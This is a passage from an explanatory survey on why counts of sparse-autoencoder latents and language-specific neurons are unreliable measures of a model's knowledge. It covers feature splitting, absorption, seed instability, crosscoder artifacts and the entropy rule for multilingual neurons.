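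Larger dictionaries also cover new topics. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes near the group for San Francisco, and the smallest had nothing similar. But new topics may be the smaller part of the growth. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

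### Dividing a fixed number of latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive how many latents each feature should get. They assume that every latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles to each other. The loss is then a sum over features, and training has to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

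where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is its number of latents, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on it when it occurs.

As with the capacity of the model itself, the best division makes one more latent equally valuable everywhere. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as $L(n) = n^{-b}$. One more latent for feature $i$ then reduces the total loss by about $p_i\, b\, n_i^{-(b+1)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

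$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+b)}$$

If $b$ is 1, a feature that is 100 times as frequent as another gets 10 times as many latents. If $b$ is 3, so that the loss falls quickly, it gets about 3 times as many. If $b$ is only 0.05, it gets about 80 times as many.

A feature's frequency affects its share of the autoencoder's latents, much as its importance affected its share of the model's capacity during the model's own training. Two equally frequent features with the same loss curve get the same number of latents, even if one determines the model's answers and the other has no effect on them. The size of the activations matters too, because the reconstruction error is squared. Doubling a feature's activations quadruples its squared error, which affects the allocation of latents about as much as making the feature four times as frequent.

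By contrast, an on-off feature, which is either absent or present at a fixed strength, never needs more than one latent. The loss on it is 1 if it has no latent. A single latent reproduces it exactly, leaving only the penalty $\lambda$, so further latents don't help. The best dictionary therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent on-off features, even if some are 100 times as frequent as others.

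A concept may also need several latents because of its shape. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. If other examples surround the concept on every side, it takes several latents, each excluding the examples on one side.

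### When one feature takes most of the dictionary

Some features vary along a curve or a surface. For example, the networks that learned modular addition placed numbers around a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such features *feature manifolds*, and they worried that a common one could use up a dictionary's latents.

A circle shows how this could happen. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reproduce any point on a circle of radius 1. But reproducing a point halfway between two of them takes both at a strength of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41, while a latent pointing directly at it would incur a penalty of only 1. If the two nearest latents always reproduce a point exactly, the average penalty is 1.27 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle, the latents did divide it into shorter and shorter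 arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

A further simulation used a dictionary of 100 million latents. The most frequent feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it received more latents, and all the others were on-off features. The dictionary found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents must have gone to the manifold. Using the number of latents as a measure of importance would therefore greatly overstate how important the manifold was to the model.

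How serious this is depends on how fast the loss falls compared with how fast features become rarer. Suppose that every feature's loss falls as $n^{-b}$ and that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. If $b$ is greater than $a$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

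When $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features.

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real autoencoders behave like this, although they can't measure $a$ or $b$ well enough to be sure. Their circle had a fixed radius, but features in real models vary in strength. When they let the radius vary, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. A circle would then get about four latents no matter how common it was.

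They also looked for signs of tiling in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. If many latents shared one manifold, neighboring latents should point in almost the same direction. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor that close, and in the one they examined further, the neighbor was always dead. In an image classifier, a larger share of latents had close neighbors, but these may be duplicates. Tiling therefore probably doesn't explain much of the splitting in language models.

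### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues measured how often a concept has to occur before a dictionary has a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They ran each name through Claude 3 Sonnet and had the model describe the five latents that responded most strongly. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions specifically indicated the concept.

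In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

A model can have a concept that has no latent of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The reconstructed activations may still contain information about the rest, because a combination of latents can represent a concept. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

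The frequency threshold may also explain why San Francisco's share of the live latents was so steady. Suppose the topic consists of many on-off features, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, and the $k$th most common occurs on a fraction $c/k$ of all tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. A dictionary with $N$ live latents includes the features that occur on more than about $1/N$ of tokens. Since $c/k > 1/N$ when $k < cN$, the topic gets about $cN$ latents, which is a share of about $c$ for any $N$.

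In this simple model, the number of latents a topic gets is proportional to the size of the dictionary and to how common the topic is. If French and Vietnamese text had the same mix of subjects and French were ten times as common, French would get ten times as many latents, no matter how well the network handled either language. A topic with an unusually large number of fairly common subtopics would get more latents than a typical topic of the same overall frequency.

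It isn't clear whether the relevant frequency is the concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a common concept was common in both. A rare concept might lack a latent because the model represents it weakly or because the autoencoder seldom encountered it, and they say they can't tell how much each contributes. They also measured frequency by searching for the concept's name with a space on each side, which overcounts a word like "lead" that has other meanings.

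In the formula of Michaud and colleagues, $p_i$ is the frequency in the text used to train the autoencoder. The model's own training data can affect the count only through the activations. If $b$ is 1, making Vietnamese ten times as common in the autoencoder's text should produce about three times as many Vietnamese latents, even though the model's Vietnamese has not improved. Changing the text while keeping the model fixed would separate the two explanations.

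### Feature absorption

The broad latent often remains in the dictionary alongside the narrow ones but fails to activate on some examples of its concept, so researchers can't just count broad latents and ignore splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S but didn't activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. They call this *feature absorption*.

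The model still used the information that "short" begins with S. The direction of the "short" latent includes a component for the letter, about a fifth as large as the one in the main S latent's direction. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, switching off the "short" latent had a much larger effect than switching off any other. The effect disappeared when they first removed the S component from that latent.

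They prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without any loss of accuracy when a specific feature never occurs without a general one. Suppose that the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. If each has its own latent, both latents are active on 5% of inputs and the general one alone is active on 20%, so the average penalty is

$$2 \times 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30$$

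If the specific latent carries both features and the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one is active, the average penalty is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Including the factor for the length of a latent's direction raises this to about 0.27, because the specific latent's direction is now $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, but absorption still has the lower penalty.

Absorption can also be partial. In one toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little. The general latent's activation was 0.22 when both features were present at full strength and 1.00 when the general feature was present alone. In another experiment, the general feature was absent from 5% of the inputs that contained the specific one, and the general latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present. A detection threshold of 0.5 would miss the general feature in the first experiment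 and detect it in the second.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer latents active at once. They think they undercounted it, because they looked only for cases in which the main latent did not activate at all and a single other latent activated in its place.

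Bussmann and colleagues give an example with gender, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responds to female words such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, Lily and Sue each have a separate latent, and the general latent does not respond to either name. The larger dictionary has one latent for "female" if a latent must respond to most female words to count, and three if it must respond only to female words.

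Mahran and Simbeck's count of 121 "female" latents could have included latents for individual heroines' names. If so, novels with more named heroines might have produced a higher count even if the model had learned nothing different about women.

### Designs that keep the general latents

Bussmann and colleagues designed the *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. Its latents have a fixed order, and training minimizes the reconstruction error of several dictionaries at once:

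$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is a reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the latent for Lily is number 40,000, the four smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct activations for "Lily" without it. A general latent for female words that was silent on "Lily" would increase the error in all four, so training keeps it active.

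They compared this design with a standard one that had the same dictionary size, the same training text and an average of 40 active latents per token. They used the 26 letters as concepts and trained a classifier to recognize each word's first letter from the latents, adding latents as long as each new one clearly improved the classifier.

| | Standard design | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
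| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Share of variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Both autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model, so the threefold difference in the number of latents per letter comes entirely from their design. One latent per letter may well be the better description, but anyone comparing counts from two models would need to check that the autoencoders had the same design. The Matryoshka version took about 50% longer to train.

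Jin and colleagues added a penalty that discourages a standard autoencoder from spreading one feature over latents with similar directions. This reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced both further but made the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that the latents of Matryoshka autoencoders can still be redundant and can differ between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling trained seven of them in sequence on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. After each run, they scored the latents in the smallest nested dictionary by how much they contributed to the model's predictions, and passed the highest-scoring ones on to the next run. Only 197 latents were selected after both of the last two runs. Latents outside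 the smallest dictionary were never candidates, so the model may have more than 197 important features. But the selection takes the model's output into account, which the ordinary loss does not.

Researchers could also try to correct a count by grouping narrow latents under the general latent they belong to and counting the groups. The usual test is whether the general latent is active whenever the narrow one is. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that passing this test isn't enough, because a latent that is active very often will pass it with many latents that don't belong to it. Absorption causes the opposite error. The latent for words beginning with S is inactive on "short", so the test would leave the "short" latent out of the group, even though the model uses the "short" latent to detect that the word begins with S.

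## Whether counts agree across dictionaries and models

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it again on the same activations with a new seed produces a different dictionary. If a concept has many more latents in one dictionary than in the other, the difference can't come from the model. The same is true when the count changes with the dictionary's size or the training method.

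### Two runs on the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both received the same text in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they matched latents across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average *cosine similarity*. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

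The latents were paired once by the patterns that activate them and once by the directions they contribute. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

Two random directions are very unlikely to reach the threshold of 0.7, even though it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and random directions in such a space almost never have a similarity above 0.2. Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries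 and increased with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. For every latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a latent with at least 0.7 similarity to it. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Most reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

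These overlaps are for whole dictionaries, and the count for a single concept could vary less between runs than they suggest. Two runs might each have 120 latents for marriage but share only 50. As a rough estimate, suppose 160 possible latents encode a concept and each has a 75% chance of appearing in a run, independently of the others. The count then averages 120, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If only four latents are possible, the count averages three, but about a quarter of runs have two or fewer.

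On this estimate, a gap like that between Mahran and Simbeck's 121 "female" and 74 "male" latents would probably still appear with a new seed, while a gap between two latents and three might not. But the estimate assumes that latents change independently. If one run learns combined latents for a topic and another learns separate ones, many latents change together, and the count can change by much more than the estimate suggests.

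Latents that don't reappear also contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted text. Removing a set of unstable latents harmed its predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. But taken together, the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual latents differed, so they were not pure noise. The number of dimensions in that region may therefore be more repeatable than the number of latents.

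The researchers also pooled the latents of autoencoders from several runs, dropped any too similar to one already in the pool, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Latent counts from such a dictionary should be more repeatable. But the method would not undo feature splitting, because separate latents for the names Lily and Sue might appear in every run and point in directions too different for either to be dropped as a duplicate.

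### What a matching score of 0.80 means

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries can agree well and that researchers should routinely report how well they do. Their score is the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient*. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

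where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of the latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing, and the score is the average similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. If three pairs have similarities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.80, although only two of the three pass a threshold of 0.7.

Song and colleagues got a score of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M with *TopK* autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active and have no sparsity penalty. Their dictionaries had 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose's, and came from a different part of the model. They also tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest score, so 0.80 is closer to the best this design can do than to what to expect from a dictionary tuned for another purpose. Song and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders agreed more across seeds than those with a sparsity penalty, whereas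 Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less.

Mean similarity was much higher for common latents than for rare ones. It was 0.96 for the most active group of pairs and 0.51 for pairs that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens. Counts for rare topics are therefore likely to be the least repeatable.

A high score also wouldn't show that the number of latents reflects the number of features. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. When they gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 features, it recovered the features almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 against the true directions, but counting latents would have given twice the true number of features. Two runs scored only 0.77 against each other, because several latents could represent the same feature and this assignment differed between runs.

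In another experiment, the data contained ten groups of 80 features each. The second group was half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The autoencoder had only 80 latents for all 800 features. The number of latents each group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group would get about 38 latents and the least common group one or two, although both contain 80 features. This gap should appear in every run, so repeating the count with new seeds would seem to support the false conclusion that more common groups contain more features.

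### Is there a correct set of units?

A stable count would be easier to interpret if there were one correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken down further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they use two methods to test whether sparse autoencoders find such a list.

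The first, *stitching*, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error increases, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the latent should replace existing latents rather than be added to them. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. They chose a separate threshold for each model, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the division also depends on that choice.

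When a GPT-2 dictionary was doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger one were novel, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 represented information that the smaller dictionary had represented with at most 768. A concept's count can therefore rise because the larger dictionary captures new information about it or because it splits the same information among more latents. Stitching can distinguish these cases for a pair of dictionaries, but it doesn't give a total that would hold for a third.

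Their second method was to train a *meta-SAE*, an autoencoder whose inputs are the directions of another autoencoder's latents. They trained it on 49,152 latents from GPT-2 and allowed 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. If Einstein's latent is partly about Germany, a count of Germany latents could include it, leave it out or count it as a fraction. Counting meta-latents instead would not avoid this problem, because researchers also have to choose how many meta-latents to allow. The meta-latents also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

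Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This makes sense for finding a latent to study or adjust, but it is awkward for counting units, because the count then depends partly on the size the researcher chose.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue the opposite in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few *atoms* from a long fixed list. They prove that if the texts contain a rich enough mixture of atoms, any shorter list that describes all the activations exactly must use at least twice as many units on some inputs. Similarly, someone who replaced the words "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree" would have one fewer word but need a clumsy combination to describe a tree in a field. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small for all the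 atoms still recovers the most common ones.

One study compared dictionaries for two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

The theory also predicts that general latents lost through splitting should return in large dictionaries. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" responded to 96% of the cases with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent responded to only 24% of them, because "ab" had its own latent. In the largest dictionaries, a general latent for "a" returned. The drop disappeared when the researchers allowed as many latents to be active at once in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest ones, so splitting may partly result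 from setting that number too low.

These results are good evidence that autoencoders don't divide activations arbitrarily, but weaker evidence for counts. The persistent 70% of a 4,096-latent dictionary is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, which would supply most of the latents in any count. Even with a full list of atoms, a researcher would have to decide which ones belong to a concept. In the largest dictionary, Peng and colleagues found a latent for food, one below it for potatoes, and one below that for hash browns and rösti. Food could have one unit or hundreds, depending on whether the researcher includes the latents below it.

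### When two latents are the same feature

With a yes-or-no threshold of 0.7, a similarity of 0.71 counts as a match and 0.69 does not. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use fractional matches instead. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, then calculate how to move all the weight from one dictionary's latents to the other's with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is low between latents that tend to be active together.

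In one small model, two latents from dictionaries trained with different seeds both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore also encoded something that other latents encoded in the first dictionary, which an ordinary match would not show.

The method may make a corrected count unnecessary for some comparisons, although it doesn't produce one. It can calculate what fraction of the weight on one group of latents goes to another group. If nearly all the weight on the French latents in one dictionary went to the French latents in another, and vice versa, the two dictionaries would largely agree about French even if one had 600 such latents and the other 200. The result still depends on how similarity between latents is defined. Suvorikova and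 colleagues prove that two latents can point in exactly the same direction and never be active together, or point at right angles and always be active together.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure departures from an ideal one-to-one match between units and concepts, which would make counting straightforward. One such departure is redundancy, which they define as distinct latents with nearly identical directions. The latents that contributed most to the total activation were more redundant than others and harder to interpret. Merging near-identical latents would therefore lower some counts more than others, but it still wouldn't give the right total, because that depends on the ideal number of concepts for the layer, which nobody knows for a language model.

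Even within one dictionary, the set of latents that respond to a concept changes with the wording. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding an adjective typically removed between 20% and 60% of the original latents, and further adjectives removed more. If latents simply listed properties, an adjective would add some without removing any.

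Feature absorption probably isn't the main cause, since Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's processing, so the information hadn't always been missing. Bolik and colleagues measure how unstable a set of latents is but offer no way to correct the set's size. Their result is a reason to count over many phrasings of a concept, since using only bare nouns could give a different set of latents than using full descriptions.

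### Dividing by two and a half

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that distinguish a chatbot's default persona from characters it plays. They wanted only latents that were active in most of the relevant samples, but splitting would divide those samples among several latents. As a rule of thumb, they assumed that a feature is split over 2.5 latents on average. If the latents share the samples equally and without overlap, each is active in 40% of them (1/2.5), so the team set the minimum at 40% for most of the positions they examined.

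No one had measured splitting in the autoencoder that Danilov and colleagues used. Their figure of 2.5 comes from tests of other autoencoders in two earlier projects, Gemma Scope and SAEBench, which gave averages of about 1.5 to 3.0. Those tests used *sparse probing*, which Bussmann and colleagues also used to count latents per first letter. Danilov and colleagues call 2.5 a heuristic and use it only to set their minimum, which is reasonable for a rough number.

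Dividing Mahran and Simbeck's counts by 2.5 to correct for splitting would reduce the 121 latents for "female" and 74 for "male" to about 48 and 30, but the ratio between them would stay the same. A correction could change the comparison only if it differed between concepts. If "female" were split three ways on average and "male" 1.5 ways, the corrected counts would be about 40 and 49, reversing their order. To correct the comparison, researchers would have to measure splitting separately for each concept.

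### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Comparing counts from two models adds another difficulty, since each model has its own activation space. A *crosscoder* avoids matching two dictionaries by training a single one on both models at once. Each latent has one activation but two directions, one for each model. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and directions $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, the usual sparsity penalty is

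$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Researchers often use crosscoders to compare a *base* model, trained only to predict text, with a version tuned to chat. A latent whose direction in the base model has almost no length seems to represent a concept that chat tuning introduced, so counting these latents seems to give the number of new concepts.

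Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the penalty can create such latents for concepts that both models have. One way is by shrinking a weak direction to nothing. Suppose that a concept contributes 4 to the chat model's activations and 1 to the base model's, and that $\lambda$ is 2. Training then looks for contributions $c$ and $b$ that minimize

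$$(4-c)^2+(1-b)^2+2(c+b)$$

The best values are $c=3$ and $b=0$. The latent appears to exist only in the chat model, although the concept is present in the base model at a quarter of the strength.

The other way is to use two latents where one would be enough. If a concept contributes 3 to each model, a shared latent has a penalty of $(3+3)\lambda$. Separate latents for the base model and the chat model have a combined penalty of $3\lambda+3\lambda$, which is the same. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent, and the extra chat-only latent inflates the count.

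Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the usual penalty, the crosscoder had about 3,200 chat-only latents. They then trained another of the same size, replacing the penalty with a limit on the average number of active latents. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions, and a pair of latents now counts as two toward the limit, while a shared latent counts as one. By the same criterion, the new crosscoder had only about 130 chat-only latents. Both crosscoders were trained on the same two models, so the roughly 24-fold difference in the count comes from the change in training method.

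They also developed a direct check for individual latents, which measures how well a scaled copy of a latent's direction in the chat model accounts for the base model's activations. If it accounts for much of them, the concept was present before tuning. Researchers can apply this check to any latent that seems to belong to only one model before counting it as new.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

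A researcher comparing two concepts in one model should at least use the same dictionary, the same detection rule and equally varied prompts for both. A researcher comparing two models with separate dictionaries should also use autoencoders that have the same design, the same number of live latents and the same typical number active at once, were trained on the same amount and kind of text, and come from corresponding layers. A difference in any of these could explain a difference in the counts.

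The random seed is the exception, because researchers need to vary it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Its dictionaries may therefore agree more than dictionaries started from different seeds would. Suppose three seeds give 118, 121 and 127 latents for a concept in one model, and 96, 124 and 131 in another. Someone who used only the first seed for each model would report a gap of 22 latents between the models, but the second model's counts differ by as much as 35 between seeds.

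## Counts and capability: the neurons of different languages

Languages are a good test of whether a neuron count reflects a model's ability. Researchers can give a model the same passage and question in twenty languages, then compare its score in each language with the number of neurons counted for that language. Several teams have counted neurons with the rule Tang and colleagues used on LLaMA-2, and the results depend heavily on what that rule selects.

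### The entropy rule

The rule is called *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE. It works as follows:

1. Run text in each language through the model, and record on what share of tokens each neuron is active. Call this $p_k$ for language $k$.
2. Divide each neuron's rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1: $q_k = p_k / \sum_j p_j$.
3. Calculate the entropy of these shares, $H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. It is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language, and highest for a neuron that is equally active in all of them.
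4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Count each of them toward every language in which it is active on more than a minimum share of tokens, which was 51.5% for LLaMA-2 70B.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its entropy is 0.75, so it may well count as French. Another neuron is active on 90% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Its entropy is 1.93, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. The rule treats it as one of the least specific neurons in the model and doesn't count it as English, although it is active more often on English than on any other language.

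The minimum in the last step excludes some neurons that respond to only one language. A neuron that is active on 40% of French tokens and never in another language has an entropy of 0, but its activation rate is below the 51.5% minimum. A neuron for French verb endings would be excluded for the same reason. The rule favors neurons that respond to most French text, whatever its topic.

The count also depends on the other languages in the comparison, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If they had added Italian, and the French neuron in the example were active on 60% of Italian tokens too, its entropy would rise from 0.75 to 1.10. The neuron might then drop out of the lowest 1%, which would lower the French count without any change in the model.

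### Seven languages in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10, in every language except English. They then switched off each language's neurons and graded the answers again.

| Language | Share of training text | Neurons | Score | Score without its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | | |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 4.19 | 2.50 |
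| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 4.30 | 2.46 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 3.51 | 2.01 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 2.86 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.70 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 4.16 | 2.84 |

The neuron counts don't predict the scores. Spanish has the most neurons and the second-lowest score, while Chinese has the highest score and fewer neurons than most. The rank correlation across the six languages with scores is −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few languages.

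The amount of training text doesn't explain the counts well either. Indonesian had about a fifth as much text as French but has slightly more neurons. Tang and colleagues also examined BLOOM 7B, whose training text was more balanced across languages. Adding up their layer-by-layer figures gives 445 neurons for English, 551 for Vietnamese, 653 for Chinese, 680 for French, 918 for Spanish and 2,823 for Indonesian. English again has the fewest, although it made up only a third of the text. Indonesian has about five times as many neurons as Vietnamese and had about half as much text.

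Counts from models of different sizes are also hard to compare, because the rule always keeps 1% of a model's neurons. LLaMA-2 7B has about 1,020 French neurons, and the 70B model has six times as many, but it also has 6.5 times as many neurons in total. French neurons make up nearly the same share of both networks, 0.29% of the 7B model and 0.27% of the 70B. The French count would have grown about as much even if the larger model's French had been no better.

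### Choosing a language and knowing it

Switching off a language's neurons clearly harms the model's answers in that language, while switching off random neurons makes little difference. But some of the harm comes from answering in the wrong language or script. When its neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, LLaMA-2 used a mixture of Traditional characters and English to answer a question about climbing Everest.

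Making the neurons more active supports the same conclusion. LLaMA-2 often answers Vietnamese questions in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activity of the Vietnamese neurons to its usual level for Vietnamese text, the share of answers in Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%, but the quality score fell from 3.70 to 3.57. For Spanish, however, the quality score rose from 3.51 to 4.02.

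Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, more cleanly separated the choice of output language from the ability to translate. They asked models to translate from English, with and without naming the target language. When the prompt didn't name French, SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 0.3 out of 100 on translation into French. Amplifying its French neurons raised the score by 24.7 points. When the prompt named French, the model scored 30.5 without amplification, and amplifying the same neurons lowered the score by 1.4 points. The model could already translate into French, and amplifying the neurons led it to use French when the prompt didn't specify a language.

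Their location fits this role. In LLaMA-2 70B, the second of 80 layers holds about 7,000 language-specific neurons, and each of the last four holds more than 1,000, while most layers in between hold around 100. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early ones convert words from different languages into a common form and the late ones convert the result back into words. If so, the count of French-specific neurons leaves out most of the information about the world that the model can express in French, because that information is stored in neurons that also respond to other languages.

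### More languages and newer models

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy rule to 21 languages in four newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, which its developers designed to be multilingual. English has the fewest neurons in all four, and Tibetan has the most.

They also tested two of the models on Belebele, a reading test with four possible answers to each question. Llama-3.1 got 84.7% right in English. In Tibetan, the language with the most neurons, it got only 31.6% right, where guessing would get 25%.

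A neuron that responds only to Tibetan letters has low entropy whether or not the model understands the sentence. No other language in the study uses those letters, so such neurons are easy to find with this rule. Gurgurov and colleagues report that languages with non-Latin scripts generally have more neurons, and suggest that complex writing systems need specialized ones.

That pattern depends on the 1% cut-off, however. Gurgurov and colleagues also counted with cut-offs up to 5%. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1, in order of reading score:

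| Language | Reading score | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.7% | 61 | 151 |
| Chinese | 77.9% | 681 | 2,286 |
| Korean | 76.7% | 556 | 1,484 |
| Danish | 74.2% | 431 | 3,344 |
| Hindi | 67.0% | 781 | 3,199 |
| Maltese | 54.2% | 617 | 5,043 |
| Tibetan | 31.6% | 1,492 | 5,687 |

Chinese has slightly more neurons than Maltese at 1%, but Maltese has more than twice as many at 5%. The order of these two languages reverses in all four models. Korean has the sixth-highest count of the 21 languages at 1% and the second-lowest at 5%. Five of the top six languages at 1% use a non-Latin script, but only two of the top six at 5% do.

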